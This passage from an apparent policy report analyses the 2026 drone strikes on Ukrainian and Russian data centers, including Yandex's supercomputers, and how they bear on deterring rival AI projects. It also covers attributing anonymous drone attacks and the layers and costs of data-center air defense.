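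On September 23, drones damaged buildings in Kyiv that held the equipment of several internet providers. Ukraine's digital ministry said about 100,000 households in and around the capital had internet problems. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) collects the providers' reports, which describe outages of widely varying severity. Utels reconnected most of its customers within about two hours. Pautina temporarily lost service on nearly half its network. Crazy Network had outages as far away as the Khmelnytskyi region in western Ukraine, after what it described as a strike on a central exchange for internet traffic.

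Russia struck again that night and damaged equipment at two web hosting companies, CityHost and MiroHost, according to NV's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). On September 25 it hit an office building with a data center owned by the telecom company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day, a strike on another office building forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

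Data centers in city office buildings are the opposite of the remote data centers that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The September 25 attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

The strikes continued into October, some with jet-powered drones, according to an Ars Technica article that Welborn (2026) reposted as *Russian Drones Strike Ukraine’s Data Centers by Exploiting Air Defense Gaps*. Later that month, Ukraine's prime minister said Russian attacks had damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv in September alone. He said Russia was hitting digital infrastructure as systematically as it hit the energy system, according to Pervak in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*.

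Russia's Defense Ministry said on September 27 that it had struck data centers run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar because they supplied the Ukrainian armed forces with high-speed internet (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin was also trying to weaken Ukraine's economy because the Russian army was suffering setbacks at the front. Officials in Kyiv feared for banks, payment systems and public services as winter approached (Sauer, *Russia strikes at heart of Ukraine’s digital economy*, 2026).

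Both explanations may be right, since soldiers and banks often use the same networks. Russia's stated reason is more specific than Iran's complaint about Amazon, because Russia named a service that particular sites provided to an army. If Russia's claim is true, some of the sites may have been lawful targets.

### Four strikes in one week

Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers came in quick succession:

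| Night or day in October 2026 | Site | Effect on the site | Known supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Yandex, Sasovo (Ryazan region) | Fire; complete shutdown | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| 8–9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action | None |
| 10–11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | Galushkin |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo (Saratov region) | Sberbank reported no disruption | One, due to start in 2027 |

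The Sasovo data center is inside a machine-tool plant called Sasta, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Ukraine has often attacked Russian factories, but the data center was probably the real target that night, because Yandex data centers were hit twice more within three days.

Sources disagree about how many large data centers Yandex has. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, counts five, as does Reuters. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* counts six and names the three that were not hit: a second one in the Vladimir region, and one each in Ivanteyevka and Mytishchi, near Moscow. Six is more convincing because Meduza lists them. The lower figure may treat the two sites in the Vladimir region as one. If there are six, Ukraine hit half of them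 in four days.

Accounts also conflict on whether Sberbank had finished its center at Balakovo. The Reuters story in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls it Russia's biggest data center and describes it as drawing power from the nearby nuclear plant, which suggests it was already working. But the site's planned supercomputer, which the state news agency RIA Novosti had said would be Russia's biggest, was not due to start until 2027. Sberbank may have opened part of the site while still building the rest.

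Sberbank said all its systems were running normally after the attack, and some Russian commentators took this as proof that the bank protected its data centers better than Yandex did. But if the new site was doing little of the bank's daily work, drones could have damaged it badly without any customer noticing.

### Outages and recovery

Yandex coped fairly well with the loss of its first site. After the Sasovo strike, its network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. The company moved its customers' work to other data centers but limited how much new computing power customers could request.

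Yandex regularly ran drills in which it switched off one of its six data centers and shifted the load to the others, according to Meduza, citing BBC News Russian. It had apparently not prepared to lose two whole sites and part of a third in four days. After the Vladimir strike, Yandex Cloud, its service for business customers, went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, a Russian technology analyst, concluded that the company had run out of spare capacity. Spare capacity at Russian refineries had similarly absorbed the early attacks but not the later ones.

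The outages left many Russians temporarily unable to order a taxi or food, make payments, check their email or use Alice, Yandex's voice assistant. Banks, shops and news sites that kept their data with Yandex also had problems. The Insider found disruptions in at least six countries. Two Russian federal systems, one for veterinary inspections and one for tracking pesticides, switched to emergency mode, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

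An industry source told the Russian business daily Kommersant that new equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's summary of the report. Others in the industry thought Yandex would find it nearly impossible to get many servers before the end of 2026. They made these forecasts in the first days after the attack, before Yandex had finished assessing the damage.

Yandex's own statements became more optimistic over the next eight weeks:

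| Date in 2026 | What Yandex said |
|---|---|
| October 8 | It could not yet confirm that it would be able to restore the equipment at Sasovo |
| October 9 | It was very hard to say when the data centers' equipment would work again |
| October 29 | The key functions of all its services were back |
| November 10 | Customers could reach 97.16% of their data in Yandex Cloud; the other 2.84% was gone for good |
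| November 19 | Users could reach 99.55% of the data on Yandex Disk |
| December 2 | Users could reach 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk |

The October statements come from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) and the business daily Vedomosti. Later statements come from Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) and Vedomosti, which on December 2 reported Yandex's account of the whole recovery.

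The last three figures cover two services. Yandex Disk stores people's photos and files, while Yandex Cloud serves businesses, so the 99.99% in December doesn't mean the lost business data came back. Meduza estimates the permanent loss in Yandex Cloud at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed critical damage to equipment and said the affected customers had no backups on its platform.

Yandex restored its key functions in three weeks, much faster than Amazon recovered in the Gulf, where one region was still offline after six months. Yandex had stronger reasons to hurry, because Russia is its home market and it could not simply move its customers to another continent. It also had three undamaged large sites, and it arranged for rival cloud companies to take over some customers' work. Yandex restored the services without replacing everything it had lost, so the three weeks do not show how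 long the data centers take to repair.

The financial damage is harder to judge. Yandex's shares fell 3% to 4% after the second strike. On October 29, the company announced that its key functions were back and withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

### Whether the supercomputers survived

For the deterrence of AI projects, the most important question about the strikes is what happened to Yandex's supercomputers Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Chervonenkis is Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer. Kommersant reports that Yandex used all three to train neural networks, including its YandexGPT models.

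Yandex did not comment on the condition of its data centers for 18 days after the first strike. During that time, four computing specialists told T-invariant, a Russian-language science outlet, that they were convinced the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. They were mainly concerned about smoke. Yandex cooled its data centers largely with outside air, so soot could have reached electronics that the flames did not, causing short circuits and corrosion. According to the article, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

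On October 26 Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to new locations. They would go back to running its services and training language models "once brought back online", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company told the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the machines work independently and that it would spread them over different sites. The state broadcaster Vesti noted that Yandex did not say when it would finish installing them.

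The specialists understood how fires damage servers, but they had apparently not inspected the ones at Yandex, and they spoke before anyone knew that the company would move the machines. Yandex had seen the machines, but it needed to reassure investors and had good reason to deny Ukraine a success. But it did admit that it had permanently lost customers' data, and many of its employees would know if its statement about the supercomputers was false.

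Satellite images don't settle the matter. The Russian outlet Agentstvo analyzed Airbus images of Sasovo from October 12, four days after the strike, and found damage to about a third of the building. According to 24 Kanal, the western part of the roof was black with soot and had what looked like holes. Most of the building looked intact from above, so Chervonenkis and Lyapunov may have been far from the flames. But the images can't show how far the smoke spread indoors, and they don't cover Vladimir, where Galushkin was.

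Moving the machines to new sites is modest evidence for Yandex's account, because a company has little reason to install ruined machines. Some parts may have needed cleaning or replacement, and Yandex may have considered this too minor to mention. The machines probably survived mostly intact, but this conclusion depends heavily on Yandex's word.

Better evidence would be a new benchmark result, a new model that Yandex had trained on the machines, or a visit by outsiders. Yandex does not appear to have announced by early December that any of the three was running again. Even by Yandex's own account, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were out of use for at least 18 days and Galushkin for at least 15. If Chervonenkis and Lyapunov had still not restarted by December 5, they had been idle for more than eight weeks.

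An attacker can therefore interrupt AI training by damaging a data center's building without destroying any chips. This delays training for less time than destroying the chips would, because the owner can move intact chips to another building with enough power and cooling.

### How far the strikes set back Russian AI

The three supercomputers matter to Russia but are tiny by American standards. They have a combined rating of 50.36 petaflops, according to The Insider, and use A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020. That rating suggests a little under 4,000 chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 for AI training, so the three machines together are equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. That is about a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, the world was adding as much AI compute as the three machines have about every 20 minutes.

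Russia cannot easily share in that growth, because Western sanctions limit its access to advanced chips. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet expert, told Reuters that Russian companies import them through indirect routes at high cost, and that replacing the chips could take a long time. In September, before the strikes, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, had said that difficulty buying these chips was the biggest reason Russia lagged in AI. The bank was talking to Chinese chipmakers, but one of its executives considered Nvidia's control of the industry's standard software an even greater problem.

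This is close to the case in which recovery depends on the compute that survives. If a strike destroyed 1,200 H100 equivalents in the United States, the owner could probably replace them within weeks. The same loss might set Yandex back six months or more.

The likely delay depends on which account of the supercomputers is right:

| If the supercomputers were | Likely interruption to training on them |
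|---|---|
| Unharmed, as Yandex said | At least two to three weeks, and perhaps two months or more |
| Dirty but repairable | Months |
| Beyond repair | Six months to several years |

The first row is the best supported. It is also an upper limit on the delay to Yandex's AI work as a whole, because the company may have other chips in its ordinary servers that it could use for training. But it would have needed some of those chips to restore its taxi, payment and email services, and it might well have put customers ahead of research.

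Sberbank, the country's other leading developer, lost less. Its most advanced working supercomputer, Christofari Neo, is in Moscow, and Reuters did not report an attack on it. If the Balakovo strike damaged the building intended for Christofari Neo's successor, the new machine may start later than 2027, but Sberbank has not announced a delay.

Neither company is known to have lost a trained model. Yandex began restoring Alice, search and maps within days, which suggests that it had usable copies of the necessary software at other sites. Russian developers can also download open-weight Chinese models, which strikes on Russian territory cannot destroy.

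By Sberbank's own estimate, Russian models were up to nine months behind the world's best before the strikes. The gap was probably larger, given how little compute Russian companies have. T-invariant warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November, but it assumed serious damage to the supercomputers. An interruption of about two months would widen Russia's gap with the United States and China, but Russia was already too far behind both for this to change who leads.

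### Ukraine's stated aim

Ukraine presented the strikes as retaliation. After the second, President Zelensky did not claim responsibility but said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). By October 14, Reuters was reporting that Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites.

Reuters also wrote that the strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of sites partly supports this. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were at sites that Ukraine hit, and Balakovo mattered for AI mainly because of a machine that had not started yet. But Kaluga, Yandex's largest data center, had no known supercomputer. An attacker who mainly wanted to disrupt daily life in Russia, as Russia had done in Kyiv, would also have had good reason to choose all three Yandex sites.

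Retaliation is therefore the better-supported explanation, though Ukraine may also have welcomed any damage to AI training. Ukraine did not demand that Russia stop training a particular model or open its computers to inspection, and there is no sign that it feared a Russian superintelligence. The strikes were deterrence by punishment rather than an attempt to deny Russia advanced AI.

Ukraine made a fairly clear threat to hit Russian data centers if Russia hit Ukrainian ones. Zelensky's word "mirror-like" also implies that Ukraine would stop if Russia did, which is close to the assurance that Schelling considered necessary.

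There is little evidence that the threat changed Russia's behavior. The possibility of retaliation had not stopped Russia from starting its campaign, although Ukraine had shown for more than two years that it could reach industrial sites deep inside Russia. On October 23, two weeks after the Sasovo strike, Ukraine's prime minister still described systematic Russian attacks on digital infrastructure as a current problem. However, his figure of ten damaged data centers covered only September, and it is unclear whether Russia hit fewer data centers after the Sasovo strike.

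Ukraine seems to have done more damage than Russia with fewer hits. Kyiv had many fairly small data centers, and some of the companies using them recovered within hours. Yandex had concentrated its work at a few large sites, which made it efficient but gave Ukraine better targets.

### Russia's response

As far as is publicly known, Russia made no nuclear threat over the data centers. Its visible response was mostly defensive. On the day of the Balakovo strike, President Vladimir Putin held an unannounced meeting on "information security" with senior officials and Gref. The Kremlin said the meeting was unrelated to the attacks. The timing makes that hard to believe, although Putin may have planned the meeting before that day's strike.

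The digital ministry said the same week that it was talking to the military about how to protect data centers. A decree Putin had signed in August already allowed the government to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. On October 11 Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for the consequences of drone and missile attacks.

Attacks on Russian data centers apparently continued after Balakovo. On November 24 the Russian news agency FederalPress wrote of mass attacks on data centers in October and November. President Trump's energy ceasefire in October would not have covered such attacks.

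This is the first known attack on a large part of a nuclear power's disclosed AI training compute, and it did not lead to nuclear war or, apparently, to the threat of one. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues works only if a state can strike a rival's AI project without setting off a catastrophe.

Russia had unusually weak reasons to escalate. It was already attacking Ukraine heavily with missiles and drones, so it had few stronger conventional responses left to threaten. It had also started the attacks on data centers, so it could not easily claim that they crossed a line. Even Ukraine's Spiderweb attack on Russian bombers had led to no public change in Russia's nuclear posture, and a search company's servers are much less important to Russia's survival than its bombers. The United States or China might react very differently to losing a project that it expected to decide the balance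 of power, especially in peacetime.

The Balakovo strike also risked hitting a nuclear power plant and a hydroelectric plant, because Sberbank had built its data center close to both. Reuters reported no damage to either plant. AI companies in other countries also want to build near large power plants, including nuclear ones. Drones that miss a data center there could do much more harm than the attacker intended, and the country under attack might not believe it was an accident.

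## Whether an attacker could stay unidentified

Ukraine said it had attacked Russia's bombers, and Iran said it had attacked Amazon's data centers, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible. The strikes on Ukrainian and Russian data centers in autumn 2026 came in an open war. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project in peacetime would have much more reason to hide its role. The best evidence on whether it could do so comes from a 2019 attack on a Saudi oil plant and from reports of unidentified drones over European airports and American bases.

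### What an attacker might hide

People use "deniable" to mean several different things. An attacker may hide its preparations so that the victim cannot stop the attack. It may hide where the drones took off and who was at the launch site. It may hide its responsibility after the attack. Or it may leave enough doubt that the victim does not retaliate, which is possible even when almost everyone suspects the right country.

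| Case | Preparation | Launch | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers, 2025 | Secret for 18 months | Soon obvious | Ukraine claimed it at once |
| Iran's strikes on Amazon, 2026 | Part of an open war | Not in dispute | Iran claimed them |
| Strikes on Ukrainian and Russian data centers, 2026 | Part of an open war | Not in dispute | Russia admitted its strikes; Ukraine hinted at its own |
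| Attack on Saudi oil plants, 2019 | Secret | Site still in dispute | The Houthis claimed it; Iran denied it |
| Unidentified drones over Europe and US bases | Unknown | Rarely traced | Mostly unknown |

In the first three cases, doubt did nothing to prevent retaliation, because the two sides were already fighting.

### The attack on Abqaiq

On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's huge oil processing plant at Abqaiq and an oil facility at Khurais. The attack halved the country's oil production, according to The National. The Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran that controls much of Yemen, quickly claimed responsibility. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several European governments dismissed the claim and blamed Iran, which denied involvement, according to Reuters' *U.N. investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (2020).

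United Nations experts who monitored sanctions on Yemen checked the Houthi claim against the physical evidence and found that the weapons lacked the range to reach the plants from Houthi territory. The weapons also approached from the north, while Yemen is to the south, according to the research organization Crisis Group. The panel concluded that the Houthis were "unlikely to be responsible" but did not say who was, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *U.N. Report*.

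Ruling out a launch from Houthi territory leaves several possibilities. Middle East Eye had reported that the drones came from Iraq, where Iran supports several militias. If so, Iran may have ordered the attack, or it may have supplied the weapons and left the decision to others. According to Crisis Group, the United States nevertheless presented the panel's report as support for its conclusion that Iran was responsible, and used it to argue for extending an arms embargo on Iran. Iran is still the most likely culprit, but the panel's finding does not prove that it was responsible.

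Identifying the weapons was not enough to identify who had launched them. The Washington Institute, a think tank, traced the delta-winged type of drone to a private display for Iran's supreme leader in 2014, but also noted that it closely resembled a Chinese drone, which derives from an Israeli one. And the UN experts thought that the Houthis had carried out other attacks with the same types of drones and missiles.

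Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States openly bombed Iran in response. The United States evidently had reasons for restraint other than Iran's denial. Three months earlier, Iran had shot down an American surveillance drone and openly claimed the attack, and President Trump still called off a strike on Iran.

### Unidentified drones over Europe

On September 22, 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights because of flying objects in its airspace. Within days there were reports of drones over three more Danish airports and the country's main fighter base. *Drones over Denmark* (Szymański, 2025) lists further sightings that week in Norway, Germany, Sweden and Finland. SpaceWar (2025) reported that Danish intelligence officials saw a pattern of "hybrid warfare", hostile acts short of open war, but lacked the information to name a culprit. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incidents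 the most serious hybrid attacks yet on Denmark's critical infrastructure, but she did not directly blame anyone either. Russia denied involvement.

Danish police closed the airport case nine months later with no suspects. They could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones at the airport, according to *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026). A week before the case closed, the Danish armed forces had concluded from soldiers' observations and technical data that drones flew over military sites several times that September. Denmark therefore has fairly good evidence of drones over its bases, but no public evidence of who sent them.

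Other investigators had similar trouble. French commandos who searched a tanker that had sailed past Denmark from a Russian oil terminal found no drones or launching equipment, an official told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2025).

Euronews (2025) found that reports of drone disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025, with a jump in September 2025. Some of that jump may have occurred because more people were watching the sky after the Copenhagen sightings and airports had more reason to close. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 incidents in 11 countries from August to November. Only four involved confirmed Russian drones, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). In all four, either NATO aircraft shot the drones down or investigators found debris.

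### Unidentified drones over US bases

In December 2023, unidentified drones swarmed Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. A retired Air Force general said in Autonomy Global's *Drones Over There, Headed Over Here* that officials had never fully attributed the flights. Air Force bases from Ohio and Utah to Britain and Germany have reported incursions since the Langley flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern*.

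On one account, the March 2026 drone flights over Barksdale, the B-52 base in Louisiana, look more like the work of a state. In *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted over strategic US Air Force*, Margolin and Katersky (2026) cite an internal briefing that described custom-built drones that resisted jamming and whose operators might have been testing the base's security. But the reported findings did not identify an operator, and a senator later described a much smaller incident of only five flights. At the end of March, Air Force Global Strike Command's *FACT CHECK* confirmed several incursions and called the federal investigation active. The Washington Times (2026) reported a belief that the activity was criminal. That is little evidence about a sponsor, because flying a drone over a military base is a federal crime whoever does it.

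Another retired general, James Poss, inferred from the skill and coordination of the Barksdale flights that a state or its proxy was behind them. He thought Iran and Russia both had a motive. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't single out one country, and it rests on no direct evidence against either.

Soon after the war with Iran began, troops jammed several drones at another base, which US Northern Command would not name. A spokesperson said "we have not determined nefarious intent" and declined to say whether anyone had recovered a drone, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military reveals more details about drone incursions at strategic base* (2026).

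On November 13, 2026, US forces drove about six drones away from RAF Lakenheath, an American fighter base in England. The Financial Times' sources suspected Iran (Reuters, *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month, FT reports*, 2026). American bases in England had raised their alert levels days earlier because of Iranian threats (Altman, *Suspected Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Just Triggered Security Response*, 2026). But nobody recovered a drone, so it is not even clear whether the drones carried weapons, cameras or nothing (i24NEWS, *Iran suspected of role in November drone swarm at US-used airbase*, 2026).

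Investigators got further with a suspected bomb plot at RAF Fairford, another base in England, because they had people to question. In late September police arrested five Britons nearby, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran denies link to suspected bomb plot at UK airbase used* (2026). They released the five on bail, then arrested a dual British-Iranian national, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Suspected plot to attack UK's Fairford airbase, used by US* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US forces respond to suspected Iranian sabotage incident at British base* reported that by November prosecutors were alleging a link to Iranian intelligence. Iran denies any role.

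Many drones may go untraced because defenders keep poor records, not because the operators are skilled. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) includes an account from Cory Siskind, whose company sells the Air Force software for analyzing sightings. According to Siskind, the head of Northern Command has said that incursions happen once or twice a day at military installations, but could not say whether they are increasing or more sensors are detecting them. Siskind also said that staff at one command used to plot sightings by hand from a spreadsheet, send them to an agency, and wait two months for a slide presentation.

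Unexplained drone sightings, such as those over airports, probably make an attacker's chances of staying anonymous look better than they are. Most of the drones flew away, none started a fire, and some may have belonged to hobbyists or never existed. A drone that explodes in a data center leaves wreckage, and the owner and its government would spend far more on finding out who sent it than anyone has spent on investigating those sightings.

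### How investigators identify an attacker

Wreckage can reveal the type of drone, where its parts came from and what explosive it carried. The drone's range and direction of flight narrow down the launch area, as they did at Abqaiq. Purchase, shipping and travel records may connect the equipment to particular people, and communications records may connect those people to a foreign intelligence service. A government's informants and intercepted messages can be the best evidence of who gave the order, but publishing that evidence may expose its source. A government can therefore be sure who was responsible and still fail to convince others.

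The flight path of a drone launched close to its target reveals less about the sponsor. But a raid like Ukraine's or Israel's involves more people inside the target country and more time in which someone might notice them. Poznansky and Sand see both raids as the work of capable states, which shortens the list of suspects. They think the long preparation also gives counterintelligence services a chance to stop a plot before launch. The United States would benefit from that chance because, as Altman reported, Northern Command lacks the sensors to detect an approaching swarm.

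In an AI standoff, one or two countries would be strong suspects because of their motive. If a leading American training cluster burned during a tense period, officials in Washington would suspect China before examining any debris. China would therefore find it hard to stay anonymous, but it would also likely be falsely accused if someone else carried out the attack.

### How much doubt is enough

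Even a strongly suspected attacker may escape retaliation if the victim is not sure enough. A simple calculation shows what "enough" depends on. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, U the cost of leaving a guilty state unpunished, and W the cost of retaliating against an innocent one. Retaliation has a lower expected cost than restraint when p × U is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

p > W / (U + W).

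If hitting the wrong country would be four times as bad as letting the attacker go unpunished, the victim should be more than 80% sure who attacked before retaliating. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, more than 50% would be enough.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and the formula leaves out the danger of starting a wider war with the guilty state, which may restrain even a victim that is certain who attacked it. The formula does show why deniability protects an attacker less after a major strike than after minor sabotage. A government that has lost a project it considers vital to its survival will see doing nothing as very harmful, so it may act on weaker evidence. It may also choose sanctions or a covert cyberattack, which need less certainty than an airstrike because a mistake would do less harm.

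### Secrecy and deterrence

A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows who is making it and what behavior it is meant to stop. Suppose a training cluster in Texas burns and nobody admits responsibility. The owner learns that someone may be able to destroy data centers, but not which of its projects prompted the attack or what it could do to prevent another. It cannot be sure the attacker was a government, so its most natural response is to add guards and rebuild.

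An anonymous attacker also cannot give the assurance that Schelling thought a threat must include, which is that the target will be spared if it complies. Promising to stop the attacks would imply that the attacker was responsible for them. After the attack on Abqaiq, Iran could not openly offer to spare Saudi oil plants in return for a concession without weakening its denial.

A state that only wants to slow a rival's project does not need credit for the attack, because destroyed chips are useless whoever destroyed them. Such covert sabotage is deterrence by denial at best, and often it does damage without deterring anyone. The state therefore has good reason to hide the quiet interference with training runs that Hendrycks and colleagues put low on their escalation ladder. Hiding works less well for drone strikes, because a long delay would require repeated strikes, and each one would give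 investigators more wreckage and a clearer pattern.

Hiding the preparations for an attack is easier to reconcile with deterrence than hiding the attacker's identity. Nuclear missile submarines are hard to find, but everyone knows which countries own them. A government could likewise announce that it would attack a certain kind of AI project without saying how. The rival would search for hidden drones and might find some, but it would know which government had threatened it.

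### Private warnings and open secrets

One reply is that a state could warn its rival's leaders privately, through diplomats or intelligence services, before or after a strike, and deny everything in public. The leaders would know who was threatening them and why, but would face less public pressure to hit back.

An attacker could also say nothing and let itself be suspected. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor. Syria said Israeli planes had entered its airspace but denied having a reactor. It did not retaliate militarily, and Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018. This is one of the closest precedents for an attack on an AI project, because one state destroyed another's unfinished and potentially decisive technology without starting a war.

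The precedent shows that silence can help both governments avoid a war, but not that an attacker can stay unidentified, because Syria knew Israel had bombed it. The silence also depended on Syria, which had reason to cooperate because it was much weaker than Israel and had a secret of its own to keep. An American president could hardly play down the loss of a giant campus that belongs to well-known companies and appears in commercial satellite images.

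Either side can leak a private warning, and the warning does not deter third countries that never hear it. The recipient also has to believe that it comes from the real attacker. The Houthis' claim of responsibility for the Abqaiq attack was probably false, and a government might also take credit for someone else's strike. A real attacker could prove its claim by revealing details that only it would know, but that would give the victim evidence to publish.

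### Blaming the wrong state

Copenhagen Airport closed in September 2025 after reported drone sightings, but Danish police could not later confirm that an attack had happened. If NATO had retaliated against Russia, it would have been responding to an unconfirmed attack. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen's refusal to name a culprit looks wise in hindsight, though it may also have let a real culprit go unpunished.

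Investigations are slow. The UN experts' findings on Abqaiq reached the press almost four months after the attack. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argues that combining hidden drones with long-range strikes can cut the time for managing a crisis from hours or days to minutes. A government that expected a second wave might feel unable to wait for laboratory results, and would instead judge who was responsible by who had a motive.

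Using motive to identify an attacker is especially risky in an AI race between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other first. A weaker country that feared them both, or a group that wanted to stop AI altogether, could attack one and expect it to blame the other. An ordinary electrical fire at a tense moment might also lead one to blame the other. No such case is publicly known.

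Governments may also have political reasons to accuse a particular enemy. In October 2026, American news outlets published a leaked intelligence memo about Iranian plots against US citizens. *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the intelligence was accurate but suspected the leak was part of an effort to justify renewing the war. Even accurate evidence may therefore fail to persuade a foreign government that distrusts the accuser. Independent investigators could help, but the UN panel on Abqaiq did not name the attacker even though it had wreckage, ranges and flight directions to work with.

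## Air defense and hardening of data centers

Air defenses and physical barriers can protect a data center even if its owner does not know who sent the drones. Both have become fairly cheap against slow drones, but the fighting in Ukraine and Russia in 2026 suggests that no site can count on stopping every drone in a wave. In the United States, data center owners have no clear legal right to stop a drone in flight, so their main option for now is to harden their buildings.

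### The layers and their prices

Air defense works in layers because every sensor and weapon misses some targets, and the first layer is only for detection. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukraine's network against Shahed-type drones, which Russia makes under the name Geran, uses radars, day-and-night cameras, and microphones that pick out the sound of a piston engine. People and software then have to combine the reports and decide whether an object is a weapon, a hobbyist's drone or a bird.

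Jamming blocks the radio link or satellite navigation signal that many drones depend on. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* found that Ukraine increasingly relied on jamming to make Shahed drones miss, because Russia launched too many each night to shoot down. Jamming does little against a drone that steers by its own camera, and it can disrupt other people's communications.

Guns fire cheap ammunition but protect only what is close to them. Interceptor drones are small, fast aircraft that ram the attacker or explode beside it. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 of them a day, and in February interceptors destroyed 70% of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. Missiles reach farther and can catch faster targets, but they cost much more.

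| Layer | Approximate price per shot | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Almost nothing once the equipment is in place | Drones that need a radio link or satellite navigation |
| Guns | Ammunition only | Slow drones at close range |
| Interceptor drones | $1,000 to $15,000 | Slow long-range drones |
| Guided rockets | $15,000 to $20,000 for the guidance kit | Slow drones, with an aircraft to fire the rocket |
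| NASAMS missile | Just over $1 million | Aircraft, cruise missiles and fast drones |
| Patriot missile | Over $3 million | Ballistic missiles and aircraft |

The cheapest interceptors are the Ukrainian ones that the Pentagon was trying to buy in March (Livingstone 2026, *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). The most expensive in that row is Merops. Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone* reports that the US Army bought 13,000 of them during the war with Iran, and gives a price of $3,500 for a self-guiding Ukrainian model. The rocket price comes from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* and the missile prices from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*.

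A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 to make, according to Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*. If an attacker sends 30 of them at $35,000 each, the attack costs about $1 million. If the defenders fire two shots at every drone, they spend $210,000 with $3,500 interceptors, $900,000 with Merops, or $180 million with Patriots.

These sums leave out the radars, the launchers and the crews on duty every night, which may well cost more than the shots. They also leave out the value of the target, and a $3 million missile is well worth firing if it saves part of a $32 billion campus like Abilene. The more serious problem is that missiles run out. Livingstone reported that the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth in three days before they asked Ukraine for help.

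Cheap interceptors don't replace expensive ones. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that long-range missiles also keep enemy aircraft at a distance, a benefit that comparisons of price per shot leave out. It adds that the cheap layers offer no meaningful defense against ballistic, hypersonic or long-range cruise missiles. Similarly, *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) found that Ukraine's truck-mounted gun crews and interceptor drones caught most slow drones in the fall, while ballistic missiles remained a gap in its defenses. Good drone defenses around a data center would therefore do more against an armed group or a poor state than against a rival with the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

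### How much warning the defenders get

A piston-engined Geran flies at 150 to 180 kilometers an hour, so it needs about six hours to cover 1,000 kilometers. Defenders may get several chances to shoot it down along the way. If they first detect it 30 kilometers from the target, they have at least ten minutes before it arrives. Meduza reports that Russia's jet-powered Geran-3 flies at 300 to 350 kilometers an hour, which would leave them five or six minutes.

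A small drone launched from ten kilometers away and flying at 100 kilometers an hour reaches a data center in six minutes, without passing any border defenses. In that time, the site's guards have to notice it, recognize it as a threat, get permission to act and hit it.

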